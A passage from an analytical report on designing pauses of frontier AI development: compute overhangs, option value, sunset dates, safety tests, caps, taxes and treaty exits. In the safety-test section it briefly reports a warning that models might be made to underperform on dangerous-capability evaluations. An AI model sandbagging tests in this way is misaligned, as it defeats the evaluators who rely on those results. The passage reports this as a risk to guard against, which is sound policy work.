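A limit on the size of training runs would create the largest overhang, because companies could keep buying chips and improving algorithms. Demand for chips might fall only slightly, since final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues can be used to roughly estimate how far AI progress could jump after a pause. On the old trend, the time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year. If training runs were capped for that year, better algorithms alone would lengthen it about 1.8-fold. When the cap ended, the developer would have four times as many chips, and a run four times as large would lengthen it another 1.9-fold. Together, these gains would return the horizon to roughly the old trend in a single step.

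In practice, developers would probably fall somewhat short, because a large run takes months and they would lack recent experience with one. Researchers also discover some improvements only by working at large scale.

Progress could also rise above the old trend. One commenter suggested that developers who can't train larger models might search harder for ways to get more from the compute they have. If some of those methods also worked in larger training runs, a developer could have better algorithms when the cap ends than it would have had without the cap. Stein-Perlman doubts this, because developers already have good reasons to look for such methods, but says he is unsure.

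Under a broader ban on all capability research, algorithms would improve much less, at least at the companies that obeyed. Chips might still accumulate if existing AI products remained profitable, and Gan's estimate of a partial recovery would then be a reasonable guide. If investors stopped paying for new data centers because they no longer expected better models, the result would be closer to the case in which compute does not grow and AI progress makes up none of the delay.

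Anthropic's delay of its next model could in principle show how much lost time a developer makes up, but outsiders don't know when the model would otherwise have been ready.

A worldwide ban on building data centers would probably create much less unused potential. Developers could keep using all their chips during the ban, so no stock of idle chips would build up. Chip designs might improve, but after two years the same money would buy only about 1.7 times as much compute. Without the ban, a developer quadrupling its compute every year would have had 16 times as much. After the ban ended, it could fall further behind that trend for a year or more while new data centers were built.

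Companies could shorten this wait by securing land, permits and power equipment during the ban. They might also stockpile chips, though chips lose value quickly and few companies would want to hold them for long without knowing when the ban would end. Algorithms would keep improving with existing compute, so each new chip would be more useful when it arrived.

A market bust would probably leave the smallest overhang, because no law would stop a company from using cheap chips or promising algorithms. Any developer with enough money could train a larger model immediately, though most would have less money. Even after investment returned, weakened suppliers and smaller research teams might keep growth below its old rate.

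The last long slump in AI ended when researchers used graphics chips to train the neural networks that revived the field. Chipmakers had greatly improved these chips during the slump to meet demand from video games. AI now accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips and memory, so a new bust would hurt the companies that make them much more than the last one did.

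## Can a pause be designed to last as long as intended and no longer?

Governments can write a pause that ends on a set date, after a safety test or in stages, but no method guarantees the right length. A set date is clear, but researchers may not have learned enough by then. A safety test fits the purpose of a pause better, but developers can try to game it, and experts may never agree on the result. A market slowdown has no designed end. It ends when building looks profitable again, whether or not building has become safer.

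### What waiting is worth

Option value, which gives firms a reason to delay construction, can also make a temporary pause better for society than building now or never building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a natural area. Nobody yet knows how much people will value it, and development would destroy it permanently. Waiting keeps both choices open until people know more.

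The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, list the conditions behind both results: the future benefits are uncertain, the investment is irreversible, and the decision-maker can learn by waiting. Under these conditions, delay can be the best choice even though it has drawbacks.

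Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an advanced AI system is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not. Waiting one period reveals whether it is safe, but payoffs then count for only 90% as much. If there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, building it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. Waiting, and then building it only if it proves safe, has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

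| Choice | Value with a 10% chance of danger | Value with a 5% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −1 | 4.5 |
| Pause, then build only if safe | 8.1 | 8.55 |
| Pause and never build | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then build regardless | −0.9 | 4.05 |

A pause that officials lift only if the system is safe is the best choice at a risk of either 5% or 10%. Even a permanent ban is better than building now if the risk is 10%, but worse if it is 5%. The conditional pause would stop being the best choice only if the risk fell below about 1%, because the harm from delay would then outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting.

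A real pause can last too long or end too early. At a 5% risk, the expected loss is 8.55 from never lifting the pause and 4.5 from lifting it regardless. At a 10% risk, the losses are 8.1 and 9, respectively. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have more reason to fear a pause that never ends than one that ends too early, and the reverse is true for people who think AI is dangerous. At a 5% risk, a pause is worse than no pause if it has more than a 47% chance of never ending, even if officials would otherwise end it correctly.

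All this assumes that people learn about a technology while they wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up. If the important facts about an AI system emerge only when somebody builds it, building it will be just as risky after a pause as before.

The 1974 results also covered only all-or-nothing choices and simple, linear benefits, whereas AI companies can build a little more or a little less. Some later economists found cases where the prospect of learning justifies investing more today. Narain and colleagues reply that one well-known case does fit the original rule, and that the real exceptions probably matter little in practice.

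### What happens if officials do nothing

Once a rule is in place, it may end, stay as it is or slowly lose its effect without any further decision.

| Rule | If nobody changes it |
|---|---|
| Sunset date | Ends on the date |
| Safety test | Continues until somebody certifies that AI has passed |
| Fixed cap on training compute | Stays, but better algorithms allow more capable models under it |
| Fixed tax on research compute | Stays, but deters less as research becomes more valuable |
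| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Stay, but research compute grows along with total compute |
| Rising cap | Loosens, and stops mattering only if it overtakes the available compute |

### Sunset dates

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a fixed date unless the authorities renew it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty whose term ends with a conference where members vote on whether to extend it. Nobody can dispute that the date has arrived, and governments have often accepted such clauses.

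If developers expect a pause to end on a fixed date without renewal, they can also spend it preparing a large expansion. The members might then have to restrict preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. A fixed date also lets lobbyists know exactly when to press for an end to the pause.

A short pause may also come at the wrong time. felipecalerof argues that preparation achieves the most in a "critical window", when AI is close to a dangerous capability but has not reached it. Suppose AI would normally take a year to pass through that window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens delays the window but does not lengthen it. If an overhang then speeds up progress, researchers get less than a year in the window.

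Gan is more favorable to early pauses. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety work, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later start does better, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model. If safety research became three times as productive as models improved, and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best start would be month 9.2. The risk would then be 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

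The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well safety research on weak models carries over to strong ones, which nobody has measured. Gan also finds that the best length for this kind of pause is either zero or the longest that competition with a rival allows, because if a few months of safety work are worth having, a few more are too.

### Safety tests

A pause could instead end when evidence shows that development has become safe. Finke wants any such condition to reflect the real danger and to let everyone verify when AI has met it. These aims often conflict. A council of experts could estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might reject the estimate or care more about other harms, such as unemployment. The council could instead publish a list of technical problems for researchers to solve. People could more easily agree on whether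 these had been solved, but the solutions might not make AI safe.

Both sides would also have reasons to influence the result. Companies would try to meet the condition regardless of its purpose, and people who wanted the pause to continue might resist good evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and using AI to look for signs of cheating.

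A test doesn't have to be perfect to make a pause worthwhile. In the example with a 10% risk, suppose the test wrongly passes a fifth of dangerous systems and wrongly fails a fifth of safe ones. The pause is still worth about 4.7, compared with −1 for building now. But if companies learned to game the test so that every safe system and 90% of dangerous ones passed, the pause's value would fall to zero.

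None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which cover subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, contains criteria for ending the agreement altogether. Most contain only rules for how a country may leave.

He recommends combining a date with a test. Countries would set up a new organization at the start of a fixed period, and at the end it would specify when AI development could safely continue. This would give the organization time to study the problem, but the countries would agree to a pause before knowing what would end it. They would also have to decide whether the restrictions continue or lapse if the organization can't agree.

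### Caps and taxes

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global system for preventing training runs above a certain size. Governments would track advanced chips, license their use and require limits built into the hardware. Officials can measure compute before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model may miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

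A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 within three years to hold capabilities steady. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that expert panels revise the cap whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full approval from the European Parliament. But the power to revise a cap quickly may also let a panel raise it under pressure.

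felipecalerof would limit all research compute, including experiments. His proposal has several layers:

- a yearly cap on each company's research compute;
- a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap;
- a separate cap on individual training runs, in case a company evades the other limits.

A company could earn a higher research cap by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. The restriction could therefore loosen for one company at a time, and each company would have a commercial reason to invest in safety.

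Research compute is harder to monitor than one large training run. A company might label experiments as work for customers or split itself into several firms, each with its own cap. Auditors could subtract the compute that serves customers from the company's total, but they would still have to check that those customers were real. The caps would also hold back only the leading companies, so others could catch up.

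felipecalerof prefers caps for dangers that might appear suddenly and taxes for harms that grow gradually, such as job losses. A cap fixes how much compute companies use but leaves the cost to them uncertain. A tax sets a price, but officials must guess how much research it will prevent.

A tax also loses its effect as research becomes more valuable. Suppose an hour of research compute costs $2 and a tax raises this to $4. A company will drop an experiment worth $2.50 per hour of compute. If the value of research rises by 50% a year, the same experiment will be worth more than $4 per hour within two years, and the company will run it. The delay ends without anyone repealing the tax, but its length depends on the market.

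To address job losses, felipecalerof proposes a tax on AI use that rises with a model's capability. He would introduce it only if evidence showed that more capable models were replacing workers. Companies might avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, which limits how high the tax could be set.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow the leading developers. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The project sees this as a stopgap until there is a rule under which training can resume. Even during the pause, engineers could make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data.

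The next option sets minimum shares, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would then share the improvements with its rivals. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once auditors saw that the research was useful.

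A rule based on percentages of compute loosens as total compute grows. Suppose, as in Gan's scenario, that a developer normally uses half its compute for capability research and that its total compute doubles every six months. The minimum shares would cut capability research to 5% of the total, a tenth of the previous amount. About 20 months later, the total would be ten times as large, and 5% of it would equal the research compute the developer had before the rule. The AI Futures Project would therefore adjust the shares as it measured capabilities. Without those adjustments, much of the rule's effect would fade.

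As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposed a similar but much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would have little effect unless models were improving quickly, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept it. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

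The last option limits risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company each month. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and a company would have to slow down when its risk exceeded the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments run it well. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

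### Fixing the delay or fixing the risk

Gan shows why no rule can guarantee both a fixed delay and a fixed level of risk unless its designers know how productive safety research is. If a rule sets compute shares in advance, AI development follows the same schedule whatever safety researchers discover. If a rule instead caps risk, the delay lasts until those researchers have made AI safe enough.

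His starting assumption about productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's example, in which better regulation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The table shows the delay in his scenario if safety research is less productive than he assumes.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay with fixed compute shares | Delay with a risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 12 months |
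| Half as much | 12 months | 25 months |
| A quarter as much | 12 months | 52 months |

Fixed shares keep the pause to its intended length, but they may not improve safety. If safety research achieves nothing, the shares in Gan's scenario raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer using dangerous models. A ceiling makes the length of the delay depend on safety, but the delay could last more than four years.

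He also works out when a government could promise both a risk ceiling and a delay of no more than 12 months:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times.
2. With all compute in safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
3. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a 12-month delay allows 30 months.
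4. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

Under one policy, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path with an eighth of its compute and keeps the rest in safety research. This fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At 69%, it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

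However, customers would get no AI services for 30 months. Gan calculates that they would lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but few developers could survive 30 months without revenue. Owners and customers would have strong reasons to demand an early repeal. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, a less disruptive version would stop service to customers for only 7.5 months. Customers would still lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years.

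Fixed shares did better than a risk ceiling in Gan's less favorable cases, although a ceiling is in principle closer to what a government wants. He compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Fixed shares lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. His version of the ceiling slows development mostly near the end, when the models in use are already dangerous.

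These figures come from invented scenarios, and Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the risk. His results are a reason to measure the productivity of safety research before a government promises how long a pause will last.

### Gradual release

A government can also raise a cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once. Suppose a cap holds training compute at 1 unit for two years while available compute quadruples each year, from 1 unit to 16. Lifting the cap would allow a sudden 16-fold increase. If the government let the cap double every three months, training compute would grow 16-fold a year, and the cap would catch up with available compute after another two years.

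A slower schedule might never end the restriction. If the cap only quadrupled each year, it would stay at a sixteenth of the available compute. If it doubled each year, the gap would widen even though the rule appeared to be loosening.

felipecalerof suggests that the government could set the path in advance and let it continue unless officials intervene. It could also set automatic triggers that slow development when AI improves too quickly or companies shift too much compute to internal research. Automatic rules act faster than a committee, but they rely on forecasts or measurements that may be wrong.

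Koh and Sanguanmoo give a mathematical argument for adjusting the speed of scaling as evidence arrives. In their model, a regulator limits how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, and changes the limit as it learns more. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately or exactly how much the company stands to gain. They prove that the best such limit gives society the largest benefit in the worst case.

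The paper also proves that, among the rules offering this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would still want to keep it later and so has no need to bind itself in advance. With a fixed ban, good news about safety could make the regulator want to lift it early.

The proof assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society and can enforce its limits. A real regulator might raise the limit because of lobbying or an approaching election. The proof is evidence for adjustable limits under good government, but it doesn't show that they would hold under political pressure.

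### Easy exits and hard exits

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, points out that a decision made in steps creates a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited loss and a meaningful choice to make when the time comes. A pause fails this test if nobody can lift it, or if it ends on a set date regardless of what researchers have found.

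If a president can end a pause in a day, companies have a reason to lobby against it as soon as it begins, and they may keep buying chips because they expect it to end soon. Developers that believe a pause will last are more likely to move staff and compute to other work. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reasons to make it hard to end.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with no end date. A country must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, and during that time it must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after withdrawal. The notes to the draft suggest that members could also move important AI infrastructure to other countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

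Strict conditions for ending a pause make it harder for one country to start a race, but they can also keep a mistaken pause in place. If safety researchers succeeded, or the danger turned out to be small, one suspicious government could delay the benefits of AI for everyone. Sanders's proposed US moratorium carries a similar risk, because most of the laws needed to end it don't address whether AI is safe.

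Finke argues that a treaty that is too hard to leave may push a country to break the rules instead. He recommends allowing countries to withdraw only for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that gets enough chips to match the members and starts building a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider pull ahead while the members waited.

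Even a treaty with no exit clause could end. Under international law, all its members can agree to terminate it, and a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify withdrawal. Finke thinks a non-member's chance to overtake the members might count as such a change. Countries can also disagree about whether a withdrawal was legal, as they have over North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

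The case for making a pause hard to leave may grow stronger as the pause continues. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause, and after 18.9 months it is too short to support a voluntary agreement. Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, so its members might need stronger inspections or tighter limits on compute well before the pause ends.

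The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year into a US-only pause, so a US law that was hard to end might last longer than its supporters wanted. An early expiry date is less of a drawback for a short domestic pause. An international pause would need more protection against one country leaving, but also a credible way for all its members to end it together.

### Why a market slowdown offers no such control

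Companies also wait for information about prices, costs and market conditions before they invest (Pindyck, 1990, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*). They can start building again without any progress in safety research.

In the worked example, a slump could end before anyone learned whether AI was safe, or long after. If its end were unrelated to safety, its value would lie between that of building afterward regardless of safety and that of never building. At a 5% risk, that is between 0 and 4.05, always less than the 4.5 from building now. At a 10% risk, it is between −0.9 and 0, slightly better than building now but far below the 8.1 from a pause that officials lift only if the system is safe.

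Safety affects profits to some extent. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers or raise insurance costs, and better safety could help a company win those customers back. But a company can profit from a system that puts people other than its customers at risk. It may also cut safety research in a slump to save money.

A government could use a slump to set up tests, hire auditors or pass a law that took effect before investment recovered. It could also use taxes to discourage companies from building, or loan guarantees to encourage them, but the length of the slowdown would then depend partly on policy. Without such measures, nobody has the authority to extend or end a slump based on whether AI is still dangerous.
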